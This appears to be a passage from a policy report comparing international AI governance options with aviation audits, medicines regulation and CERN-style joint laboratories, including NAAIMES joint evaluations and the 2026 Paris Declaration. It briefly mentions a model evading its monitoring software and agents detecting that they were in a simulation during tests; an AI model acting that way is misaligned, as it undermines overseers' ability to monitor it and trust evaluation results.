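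ICAO reported in July 2026 that the average score reached 69% in 2025. The typical country therefore falls well short of full compliance, even in one of the most successful systems of international regulation. ICAO also scores eight "critical elements" of a regulator's work, such as its laws and its staff. The lowest score in 2022–2024 was for resolving safety problems, at 57.14%, according to ICAO's *USOAP Report 2022 2024*. Surveillance and qualified staff scored around 63%. Governments also had ten audit activities postponed in those three years.

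### Where the penalties come from

ICAO does not punish a country that fails its audit, but other countries can restrict that country's airlines. The US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), does this through its own rating programme. When a foreign airline applies to fly to the United States, the FAA assesses the regulator in the airline's home country, normally by visiting it. The FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* lists two ratings: Category 1 if a country's regulator meets ICAO standards, and Category 2 if it does not.

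Airlines from a Category 2 country can keep their existing flights to the United States but cannot add new ones. BNamericas' *Mexico looks to recover air safety rating after FAA clips its wings* explains that US airlines also have to stop selling seats on those flights under their own names. Mexico received this rating in 2021. Two years later, the head of its air transport chamber said the downgrade had cost Mexican airlines more than $1 billion (Skift, 2023), though she was speaking for the companies that wanted the higher rating back.

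The European Union goes further and bans airlines. It created its list of banned airlines in 2005, after European citizens died in crashes involving airlines from Egypt, Tunisia, Colombia, Peru and Indonesia. According to Pierobon (2016), investigators found that inadequate oversight by the airlines and their regulators was a common factor. The EU can list a single airline or, if it distrusts the regulator, every airline in the country. Wood (2026) reports that by July 2026 the EU had banned 154 airlines and identified 16 countries with inadequate oversight. A banned airline can still use aircraft and crews from airlines that are not banned, according to EUbusiness.

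Few studies measure how much harm these penalties do. Sarmidi, Khairuddin and Zainuddin (2021), in *The Economic Impacts of Air Safety Rating Downgrade for Malaysia*, compared six countries that the FAA had downgraded with twelve others, using data from 1994 to 2018. They estimate that a downgrade reduced air passenger numbers by 22.7%, but the result is statistically significant only at the 10% level. They cite an earlier study of the Philippines, which found that the US downgrade had little effect on aviation, while the EU ban that followed caused a significant fall in tourism. A penalty's effect probably depends on how much business the country does with whoever imposes it.

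### Thailand, 2015 to 2025

ICAO's auditors found 33 significant safety concerns in Thailand in January 2015, and in June ICAO red-flagged the country on its website. Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. In December the FAA downgraded Thailand to Category 2, citing a shortage of technical officers and problems in certifying the transport of hazardous goods, according to Reuters' *US reinstates Thailand's top aviation safety rating* (2025).

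Thailand replaced its aviation department with a new regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority of Thailand (CAAT), that October. CAAT's *How Thailand lifts the red flag status* (2017) describes the work that followed. A subsidiary of the British regulator supplied experts, and Japanese and French officials helped with audits and training. Every Thai airline with international flights had to earn its operating certificate again. Nine had done so by 1 September 2017, and the rest had to suspend their international flights. ICAO sent a team that month and lifted the red flag on 6 October.

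Thailand still had 463 audit findings to resolve, down from 572, by CAAT's count. Thailand's audit score had risen only from 33.53% to 41.11%, and it reached 65.83% in 2019, according to Asian Aviation's *CAAT: Thailand scores high on safety audit*. In the 2025 audit, Thailand scored a preliminary 91.35% in the areas that CAAT oversees directly. The global average was 70.5%, according to The Bangladesh Monitor's *Thailand scores high in ICAO aviation safety audit*. The FAA restored Category 1 in April 2025, seven and a half years after ICAO had lifted its flag.

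Thailand's recovery supports the idea that a public failing grade and lost markets can make a government rebuild its regulator. But the American penalty probably mattered less than it seems. Thai Airways had ended its loss-making US flights shortly before the downgrade and had no immediate plans to resume them in 2025, ch-aviation reported. The red flag, the restrictions in Asia and the foreign experts are more likely explanations for the quick start. Thailand still needed more than two years to resolve its most serious problems. An AI regulator two years behind would be judging models several generations out of date.

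### Learning from crashes without assigning blame

Competing airlines and manufacturers learn from each other's accidents. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the country where a crash happens leads the investigation. Investigators from the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and from its operator's country, can take part. They aim only to prevent another accident and leave blame and compensation to the courts. They normally publish a final report, so rival manufacturers can check their own aircraft for the same fault. Many countries investigate accidents badly. Accident investigation had the lowest average score of any audit area in 2022–2024, at 56.05%.

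Most warnings of safety problems come from flights that land safely. In the United States, pilots and controllers can report mistakes to a confidential system run by NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days. Airlines also pool recorded flight data through the ASIAS programme, under rules that keep crews anonymous. Its members receive general summaries of incidents and accidents, as *Quantitative Assessments of Runway Excursion Precursors using Mode S data* (2019) explains.

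AI developers could use a similar system to report, for example, that a model had evaded its monitoring software, though their incentives are weaker than those of airlines. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) attributes aviation's record partly to the close match between the industry's interests and public safety. A crash kills an airline's own customers and quickly makes headlines. Much of the harm from AI could fall on people who never used the product, and the developer may be hard to identify.

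### Whether the audits make flying safer

Worldwide, passenger deaths fell from one per 350,000 boardings in 1968–1977 to one per 13.7 million in 2018–2022, according to Dizikes's *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*. ICAO counted 85 accidents on 38 million scheduled commercial flights in 2025, or 2.2 per million departures. Four of those accidents were fatal, killing 387 people, 260 of them in an Air India crash at Ahmedabad, the Flight Safety Foundation reported.

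Trager and colleagues note that accidents fell from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, even though airlines carried thousands of times as many passengers. But jet engines, radar, simulators and better navigation also arrived in those years, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from ICAO.

Comparisons between countries are a little more informative. Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015), in *International standardization compliance in aviation*, found a relationship between compliance with ICAO standards and fatality rates. Spence (2013), in the master's thesis behind that article, *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation*, reports that fatality rates fall as compliance rises, whatever a country's wealth. This correlation still doesn't show that compliance reduces deaths, because a competent government may score well in audits and also have good airports, honest officials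 and well-trained pilots.

The evidence on private audits has the same problem. InTravel Report (2026) notes that airlines on the audit register of the International Air Transport Association, the industry's trade body, had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 2.55 for other airlines. However, safer airlines may be more willing to undergo an audit. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of an audit or a rating on safety. There is better evidence that penalties change what governments do than that they save lives.

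### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX exposed a failure at the FAA, the regulator that others trusted most. The FAA had certified the aircraft in 2017, and regulators elsewhere had largely relied on its work. Boeing had added software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time, and false readings led to two crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and Ethiopia in March 2019, that killed 346 people.

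The FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing employees who were supposed to act on its behalf. In internal surveys, 39% of these employees perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29% feared consequences for reporting safety concerns, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. An ICAO audit could hardly have caught the fault, since it examines how a country regulates and does not review individual aircraft designs.

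After the first crash, regulators around the world left the MAX flying while the FAA told pilots how to respond to the fault. After the second, on 10 March 2019, they stopped waiting for the FAA:

- 11 March: China and Indonesia grounded the aircraft. The FAA said it was still airworthy.
- 12 March: Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU followed.
- 13 March: Canada grounded it, and the United States did so a few hours later.

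China's motives may have been mixed, since it was in a trade dispute with the United States at the time, but that does not explain why America's allies also acted before the FAA. Recognition had been almost automatic for years, yet it broke down in three days without any decision by ICAO. It also returned slowly. The FAA cleared a modified MAX in November 2020, but the EU's regulator did its own review and took until January 2021. Chinese airlines did not resume passenger flights with the MAX until January 2023.

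Other regulators could react this quickly because they had their own engineers and the power to close their airspace. Under the IAIO scheme, regulators would know much less about a foreign model, because its home regulator would keep the technical details private. Trager and colleagues would let countries assess foreign regulators themselves, as the FAA does. For that to work as it did with the MAX, several countries would need experts who could judge a frontier model independently.

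Governments can order a model out of service, as they ground aircraft, if it runs only on its developer's computers. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, briefly withdrew two of its models in June 2026 after a US order restricting foreign access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026). No regulator could withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

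### Amodei's case for an FAA for AI

Jurisdictional certification requires a national regulator that can be certified, and the United States does not have a suitable one. Its early-access scheme is voluntary and involves no licences, so the country would fail the IAIO test that Trager and colleagues outline.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI now resembles cars, aircraft and drugs, which are essential to the economy but can kill many people if badly designed. He would model its regulation on agencies like the FAA. Qualified third parties would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or for private organisations that the government authorises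 and inspects. If the tests revealed an unacceptable danger, the government could block the model's release or have it withdrawn. Developers would also have to report serious incidents promptly.

This is mainly a proposal for American law, though Amodei wants other countries to adopt compatible standards. Sam Altman of OpenAI has also cited aviation rules as a model for an international body. Both men run companies that would have to follow the rules, and large companies can afford compliance more easily than small ones.

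David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, dismissed the idea as a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American driving-licence offices notorious for long queues. Kahn (2026) replied in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. Aviation is a fair example, with nearly 5 billion passengers in 2025, though its success does not show that the same kind of regulation could keep up with AI.

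### Slow aircraft, fast models

A new airliner takes years to certify and then flies for decades, and regulators can learn what goes wrong from tens of millions of flights a year. A frontier AI model, by contrast, may have a successor within months. It has no comparable accident record, and its developer may not know everything it can do.

Amodei shares part of this worry. He says AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now write most of the leading AI companies' code, while Congress can take several years to act. He also warns against fixed lists of requirements. Based on Anthropic's experience with its own safety policy, he thinks trivial requirements could take up 95% of the compliance effort while the list misses some of the biggest risks.

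Supporters usually reply that aviation also began without a long safety record. Governments agreed on the Chicago Convention when flying was far more dangerous than it is now, then built that record by investigating accidents and revising their standards. An AI regulator could likewise start with incident reports and rough tests. Trager and colleagues propose that the IAIO revise its standards often and leave governments some freedom in how to meet them.

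This reply works for harms that society can survive and learn from. It is weaker for the catastrophes that worry many supporters of a coalition, because regulators cannot wait for the first few before they write the rules. Amodei himself expects that AI may soon resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and may then need stricter control. The 737 MAX is also an awkward precedent, because a software change to a design that had been in service for half a century got past the world's most experienced aviation regulator.

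## Shared guidelines and mutual recognition, on the pharmaceutical model

Medicines regulators agree on the tests a new drug needs, use some of each other's factory inspections and sometimes review applications together, but each decides for itself which drugs companies may sell in its country. No organisation like ICAO oversees them. A coalition on this model would be a network of national AI regulators and AI security institutes that agree on tests and accept one another's results.

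The arguments for a mutual-recognition network are mostly practical. Governments can start one without a treaty, and none has to obey a foreign body. A developer could put a model through one set of dangerous-capability tests instead of ten, and a country that cannot afford to test frontier models could use the results of one that can. The network could begin with a few willing members and admit others as they reach its standard.

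This model's weakness is its lack of penalties. Medicines regulators hardly need any, because almost every country bans the sale of unapproved drugs, so a company has to satisfy the regulator before it earns anything. Few countries have a comparable law for AI models. Until its members passed one, an AI network would depend on developers' goodwill.

### From concept paper to national rule

In the 1980s a company that wanted to sell a drug in Europe, Japan and the United States often had to repeat similar studies, because each regulator asked for slightly different ones. In response, regulators and industry associations from the three regions founded what is now the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH) in 1990. It became a non-profit body under Swiss law in 2015, according to *The International Council for Harmonisation* by IFPMA, the drug industry's international federation. By June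 2026 it had 25 members and 43 observers, according to *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2026) by Swissmedic, the Swiss regulator.

An ICH guideline starts as a short concept paper. If the members accept the topic, regulators and industry nominate experts to a working group, and the guideline goes through five steps:

1. The experts agree on a technical document.
2. ICH's Assembly endorses the document, and the regulators turn it into a draft guideline.
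3. Regulators publish the draft for comment, and the experts revise it.
4. The regulators in the Assembly adopt the final version.
5. Each regulator brings the guideline into force at home, through its own laws or guidance.

ICH guidelines can be very specific. For a drug taken for years to treat a condition that isn't life-threatening, ICH expects safety data from about 1,500 people, including 300 to 600 treated for six months and at least 100 treated for a year. But reaching agreement is slow. In November 2025 ICH adopted a standard electronic template for clinical-trial plans, as RQA's *ICH Assembly Meeting, Singapore* (2025) reports, seven years after taking up the topic.

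Since the early 2000s, companies have also been able to use a common application file, the Common Technical Document. The first of its five parts contains each country's own forms, and the other four contain summaries, manufacturing data, laboratory and animal studies, and clinical trials. A company can send almost the same file to every regulator, though the regulators may still reach different decisions.

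### Using another regulator's work

Regulators also have to check that factories make drugs properly. More than 50 inspection authorities belong to the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), which began in 1995. Before an authority joins, existing members examine its laws and watch its inspectors at work. Members use the same manufacturing guide and train inspectors together, but they do not have to accept one another's inspections.

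That takes a separate agreement. The United States and the European Union signed one in 1998, but the part on medicines stalled for years. They revised it in 2017, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then assessed the inspectorates of the EU's member countries one by one. It recognised the first eight in November 2017 and the last in July 2019. Each side can now rely on the other's inspections of domestic factories and send more of its own inspectors to countries such as India and China. Importers in the EU no longer have to retest batches that American manufacturers have already tested. The agreement doesn't cover approvals, so the FDA can accept an Italian inspection report on a factory and still reject the drug made there.

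Some regulators go further and review drugs together. Under Project Orbis, which the FDA started in 2019, a company submits a cancer drug to several regulators at about the same time. The reviewers discuss the evidence, and each regulator makes its own decision. In the first year they received 60 applications and granted 38 approvals. The median time to approval was 4.2 months at the FDA and 4.4 months at its partners, which before Orbis had often received applications much later than the FDA. These figures don't measure how much time Orbis saved, because there was no comparison group and companies may have chosen their most promising drugs.

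The World Health Organization (WHO) does much of the assessment that countries with small regulators would otherwise have to do themselves. Since 2001 its prequalification programme has assessed medicines for diseases such as HIV and malaria and inspected the factories that make them, and UN agencies use its list when they buy drugs. With the company's consent, WHO also shares its confidential reports with national regulators, who can then make their own decision without repeating the assessment. They aim to decide within 90 days.

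WHO also had to decide which national regulators to trust. It used to base its "stringent regulatory authority" label on ICH membership, but proposed a new definition as ICH expanded, according to Citeline's *ICH Expansion Prompts WHO To Review Definition Of 'Stringent Regulatory Authorities'*. It now assesses regulators individually. An AI network would face the same problem as it grew, since membership would not prove that an institute can test a frontier model.

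### The contaminated heparin of 2007–2008

Heparin is a blood thinner made from pig intestines. In late 2007, American dialysis patients who received it began to have severe allergic reactions. The American company Baxter had bought the active ingredient from a plant in Changzhou, China. The FDA had approved the plant in 2004 without inspecting it, because it mistook the plant for another with a similar name. China's drug regulator had not inspected it either, since the plant had registered as a chemical producer.

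Somebody in the supply chain had mixed in a much cheaper substance, oversulfated chondroitin sulfate, which behaved so much like heparin that standard laboratory tests did not detect it. By April 2008 the FDA had reports of 81 deaths after such reactions, though it could not establish how many the contaminant had caused. At least ten countries found contaminated heparin.

Mutual recognition would not have prevented this, because there was no inspection to recognise. A network needs a record of who has checked what, or each member may assume that another has done it. The failure of the laboratory tests is more worrying for AI, because when every regulator uses the same test, anything that wrongly passes it will get past all of them. Scientists developed better tests within weeks, and the FDA opened offices in China that November, but they acted only after patients had fallen ill.

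### Who writes the guidelines

Critics of ICH object that companies help write the rules for their own products, and that a few rich countries set standards for everyone else. Regulators and industry associations from three rich regions founded ICH, and the associations still have seats in its Assembly. One early guideline let companies run a single long-term toxicity study in dogs and other non-rodents, but it also loosened the American rule. The United States had asked for twelve months and Europe for six, and ICH settled on nine.

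Defenders of ICH reply that only regulators can vote to adopt a guideline, and that industry has data and technical knowledge that regulators need. Membership has also widened. Swissmedic's *Meeting of the International Council for Harmonisation* (2025) reports that Nigeria and South Africa joined in November 2025, and Citeline's *Brazilian Regulator Wins Place On ICH Management Committee* reports that Brazil's regulator has won a seat on that committee. But SBE News (2025) notes that before joining, a regulator must have implemented at least three ICH guidelines, on drug stability, the manufacture of active ingredients and clinical trials. New members can influence future guidelines, but must first accept important ones that others wrote.

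### NAAIMES and its joint tests

The closest counterpart in AI is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator. *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, attributes the change to "long-term priorities and pace of AI development". NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says American officials want the network's practices to "reflect American values,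 and counter authoritarian influence".

The network has published three joint tests, all meant to improve testing methods rather than judge particular models. In the first, in late 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes each gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B the same set of school maths problems. Their scores differed by more than five percentage points (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The teams compared their code and transcripts and traced the gap to differences in how their software extracted the model's answers and the length it allowed them. After the correction, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4%.

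Debugging could not remove another gap between the American and British scores. On a reading test that included unanswerable questions, the model scored 82.7 out of 100 in the American run and 73.3 in the British one, because the Americans had put more effort into their prompts. Both scores are valid, but the American one is closer to what the model can do with skilled prompting, and the British one to what it does with basic instructions.

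In the second exercise, in February 2025, the institutes tested the safeguards of two models in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that human reviewers found, on average, 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. A third AI model graded the same responses and disagreed with the human reviewers most often in Japanese, in 18.9% of cases. It often passed responses that opened with a warning but then gave the harmful information.

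The third exercise, in July 2025, covered agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent handled an average of 46% of the fraud and data-leak tasks safely and the other handled 23%. AI judges disagreed with human reviewers in 15% to 41% of cases, depending on the judge and the language. Some agents detected that they were in a simulation. In the separate cybersecurity tests, signs of faults in the test environment appeared in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's.

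Canadian reviewers found that agents working in Farsi sometimes did less harm than in English only because they could not use the tools. The reviewers expected the agents to become less safe as their Farsi improved. A passing score could therefore mean either that a model had refused to do harm or that it had tried and failed.

The complaint about who writes the rules can also be made about AI. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examines what each institute did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the third exercise, but has no documented model runs in any of them. Canada, a wealthier country, has none either, so money alone doesn't explain the division of labour, and the records do not show whether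 either country chose its role. AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, and Kenya's reviewers speak Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues looked for a later joint test and found none.

### What the institutes have agreed

In February 2026 NAAIMES published eight areas of consensus on automated evaluations, which UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Evaluators should:

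- decide what a test is for before running it
- publish enough detail for others to repeat it
- match the test settings to its purpose
- check the results for faults, for example by reading transcripts
- describe each evaluation separately
- make the main findings clear to non-specialists
- give estimates of uncertainty and make the test realistic
- consider different languages and cultures.

Most of these points address problems that the joint tests had exposed. They are far more general than an ICH guideline. The members left five questions open, including how much to reveal about dangerous capabilities and how to test a complete AI system as well as the model inside it. They could not agree on how flexible a report template should be, whereas ICH had adopted its trial template three months earlier.

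NAAIMES published a longer guide in July, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It explains how to choose an existing test, bring out a model's full ability and find errors in the setup. It doesn't cover agents, attempts to break a model's safeguards, or studies of how much a model helps people carry out a task. It also doesn't explain how to interpret results, including which ones should cause concern. The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

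### The Paris Declaration

On 9 November 2026, governments and companies signed a declaration that gives NAAIMES a part in a wider plan. The text published by the Government of the Netherlands, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), lists nine governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Press reports counted six countries and ten companies, matching an earlier list in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). According to the Canadian page, the declaration is still open to new endorsements.

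| Subject | Commitment | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Common evaluation framework | Build a shared framework for testing frontier models and managing their risks, with common technical standards | The deadline and the level of acceptable risk |
| Shared repository | Publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository | What counts as sensitive |
| Safety standards | Comply with standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation | What happens where no authority has set any |
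| Independent evaluation | Developers disclose capabilities and known risks, and support outside tests "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" | Who decides when a test is appropriate |
| Shutdown | Developers can stop models within their control, including during training and internal use | Copies that other people have downloaded |
| Incident alerts | Share information on serious incidents and develop early warning | Whether to create a joint mechanism at all |
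| Liability | Governments recognise the need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders | Who would pay |
| Whistleblowers | Governments offer confidential channels and protection from retaliation | How each country would do so |

The whistleblower promise is among the firmest, and governments can keep it on their own. The promise on incident alerts is much weaker, since the signatories agree only to explore whether a cooperation mechanism would be useful. Many countries would have little information to share through one. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

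The declaration names no penalty, and Scott (2026) notes in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that nobody has yet explained how the commitments will be enforced. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US Treasury Secretary joined the discussions. Only four of the ten NAAIMES members signed in their own right.

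### What recognising an evaluation would take

Suppose the British institute tests an American model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and Japan wants to use the result. Japan would first need to know that its users will get the same model, with the same safeguards and tools. It would also need the test settings and transcripts, since the school maths exercise showed how much a small software difference can change a score. Canada's institute argues in ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* that a report should contain enough for others to understand and trust the results. But for biological weapons, the details that would convince Japan might also help an attacker, so the two governments would need a confidential channel like the one WHO uses for its assessment reports.

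Japan would then have to decide whether to trust the testers. Experts from other institutes could watch an evaluation, on the PIC/S model, and check that the developer did not influence it. An institute could pass such an assessment for one kind of test and not for others. None of this requires a new international authority. The standard format promised in the Paris Declaration would help.

Agreeing on what the result means is much harder. Before a large drug trial begins, the company and the regulators usually settle on an endpoint, the outcome that will show whether the drug works. For a cancer drug this may be how long patients live, and for a diabetes drug the level of sugar in their blood. Most AI evaluations lack accepted endpoints. If a model answers 70% of a set of difficult virology questions correctly, Britain may call it dangerous and Japan may not, even if both trust the score.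 The risk thresholds that ministers discussed at Seoul could have served this purpose, but later summits dropped them.

Medicines regulators also disagree when the link between a measurement and the real outcome is uncertain. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, because it removed a protein called amyloid from patients' brains. The EU's medicines agency recommended refusing it because the trials had not clearly shown that patients got better. Most AI test scores resemble the amyloid measurement, because they measure something that may lead to harm rather than the harm itself.

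Governments could therefore accept each other's test records well before they accept each other's verdicts. That would spare developers some duplicate tests and give countries like Kenya evidence they cannot produce alone. Each country would still need people who can interpret the evidence and a law that lets them act on it.

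## A joint laboratory owned by many countries

A network of regulators can compare test results, but private companies still decide what to build. Supporters of a joint laboratory want governments to build frontier AI together, or at least to do the research that companies neglect. They often call it a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory. People use the name for several incompatible plans, most of which would give the laboratory no power over other developers, just as CERN has no power over physicists elsewhere.

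### What CERN is

Twelve European states signed CERN's founding convention in 1953. The convention limits CERN to research "of a pure scientific and fundamental character". It rules out work for military purposes and requires CERN to publish its results or make them generally available.

Members pay according to their national income, and the annual budget is well over a billion Swiss francs. Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth of it, but every member has one vote in the governing Council. Non-members can also take part; the United States has never joined but contributed about $500 million to CERN's largest accelerator and its detectors.

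CERN has no authority over research done elsewhere. The United States ran a competing accelerator near Chicago until 2011. CERN leads the field because its members paid for a bigger machine, while Congress cancelled an even larger American one in 1993. CERN's strongest sanction is to stop working with a country, as it did with Russia in November 2024 over the invasion of Ukraine. This shut Russian institutes out of most of CERN's work but did not limit what Russia could build at home.

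### Four designs under one name

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI research council in 2024 that would pool resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN". *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, describes what such a body might look like. It would run three to ten research programmes on neglected ways to make AI trustworthy, such as systems with mathematically proven limits on their behaviour, rather than compete with American companies at methods those companies know better. Researchers would work at a single site, with the computers at up to five others.

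In October 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a far more drastic plan, a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks.) Its member states would ban all other advanced AI development. The proposal does not address whether governments would agree to this or what laws the ban would need.

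Belfield wants the United States to lead a partnership of democratic allies and Western companies, and considers a joint project with China neither feasible nor desirable. Belfield considers CERN a poor model for the partnership because particle physics has little military use, and sees a closer one in the F-35 fighter programme, in which allies that pay more get more of the technology and earlier access. The partnership would order the next generation of AI chips in advance and train one frontier model as a pilot. If the pilot went well, governments would merge the remaining private and national projects into the partnership, and chipmakers might eventually sell their best chips only to the partnership for a period.

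The fourth design leaves out the two leading countries, the United States and China. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by an Oxford University research group, focuses on "bridge powers", countries with AI talent and some computing power but too little to reach the frontier alone. Such a country can rely on American or Chinese models, whose owners may cut it off, or do without them and fall behind. The blueprint argues that a joint project is the only affordable alternative.

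| Design | Members | Funding | Who may use the results | Private developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory for trustworthy AI | EU countries, perhaps others later | €30–35 billion over three years from governments and companies | Anyone, for open research; members and partner companies, for the rest | Carry on, and can become partners |
| MAGIC | Every state that signs | Member states | Member states | Must give up advanced AI but may build narrow systems |
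| Allied partnership | The United States and its allies, with companies | Governments, companies and investors | The United States first, then allies and partners | Join as partners, and may later be unable to buy the best chips outside it |
| Bridge-power project | Countries other than the United States and China | Money, computing power, data or staff from members | Members, under licence, possibly in proportion to what they put in | Carry on, and can build products on the shared models |

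The bridge-power project would run on American chips, so the US government could stop it by refusing to export them, a weakness its supporters acknowledge. Its claim to talent is also weaker than it looks. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as having ties outside the United States and China, but the figure includes anyone who comes from another country, even if they settled in California long ago.

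### Intelsat and Airbus

Giving each country one vote works for CERN partly because little money and no military advantage depend on its Council's decisions. The members of two other joint projects had to divide something more valuable.

Intelsat began in 1964 as an intergovernmental venture to run communications satellites. Members' votes depended on how much they invested, and the American company Comsat started with 61% of the votes, although important decisions also needed some support from other members. A permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 tied each member's share to its use of the system and limited any one member to 40% of the board's votes. The United States had accepted that others could outvote it on a strategic technology. Belfield doubts that it would do so again, and expects it to consult its allies on AI but make the decisions itself.

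Intelsat also came closer than CERN to restricting competitors. A member that wanted a separate international satellite system had to consult Intelsat first, to avoid doing Intelsat significant economic harm. But Intelsat could only make recommendations. The Soviet Union and its allies set up their own network in 1971, the United States opened the market to private competitors in 1984, and Intelsat itself became a private company in 2001.

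Airbus is the more encouraging example for the bridge powers. French and West German companies founded it in 1970 with half the shares each, so neither could outvote the other. A Spanish partner soon took 4.2%, and British Aerospace bought 20% in 1979. Their governments lent money to develop new aircraft, and each partner's factories built part of every plane. This division of work contributed to delays on the A380, which fell about two years behind schedule in 2006, largely because German and French engineers had used incompatible versions of the same design software. Airbus did not overtake Boeing in deliveries until 2003, 33 years after its founding. A joint AI project could not wait nearly that long, because its rivals replace their models within months.

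### The money

Juijn and colleagues put the cost of their laboratory at €31.5 billion over three years:

- €13 billion for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips"
- €11.5 billion to connect and house them
- €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff, at an average of €500,000 a year each
- €2.5 billion for energy and other running costs.

That is about €10.5 billion a year, or some $12 billion. In February 2026, Alphabet, Google's parent company, forecast capital spending of $175–185 billion for the year, roughly fifteen times as much. Amazon planned to spend about $200 billion. Most of this money goes on data centres, though not all of it is for AI. In 2025, according to figures that Abecassis and colleagues cite, American companies expected to spend over $300 billion on AI infrastructure and China nearly $100 billion.

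Abecassis and colleagues do not set a budget, but they project that the largest computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion in 2028, up from $3 billion in 2025, and that the largest training run will cost $6.6 billion. These projections could easily be too low. For 2026, they assumed a training run would cost $1.15 billion, while noting that Anthropic's chief executive had expected $5–10 billion. Belfield thinks the allied partnership could need hundreds of billions of dollars, which is one reason to include companies that already have the money.

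Supporters of the cheaper designs reply that clever methods can make up for a smaller budget. Abecassis and colleagues point to DeepSeek in China and Mistral in France, whose models came fairly close to the best ones despite lower spending. But both companies were following the leaders, and the same blueprint argues that followers remain dependent and fall further behind. The examples show that a joint laboratory could build a good model, but not that it could reach the frontier. Only MAGIC could manage on a modest budget, because its members would allow no competitors.

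### What Europe has set up

The European Commission first applied the CERN comparison to computers. In February 2025 it announced a €20 billion fund for "AI gigafactories", very large computing centres for companies and scientists to share. Abecassis and colleagues expected five of them to be running by 2027, but the EU did not invite bids until July 2026, when it called for seven, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

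The nearest thing to von der Leyen's research council is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe. It supports scientists who use AI and does not build frontier models. Its online hub, which opened on 15 October 2026, helps researchers find data, computing power and expertise, according to EGI's *RAISE Hub* (2026). Companies such as Nvidia, Mistral and Google DeepMind have pledged support, which may include models, computing time or training, according to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026). Breizh-Info's *Intelligence artificielle* (2026) gives the starting budget as €107 million, with more than €3 billion a year to follow by 2028.

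On 2 December 2026, seven EU countries (Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland) launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission's support. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes a non-profit laboratory for open science that is meant to keep talent in Europe and produce new companies. It starts with more than €1 billion, including €800 million over five years from private partners such as the chipmaker AMD. Work should begin in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*.

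The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million GPU hours a year, a GPU being the kind of chip that trains AI. A year has 8,760 hours, so this equals

100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400 chips running without a break.

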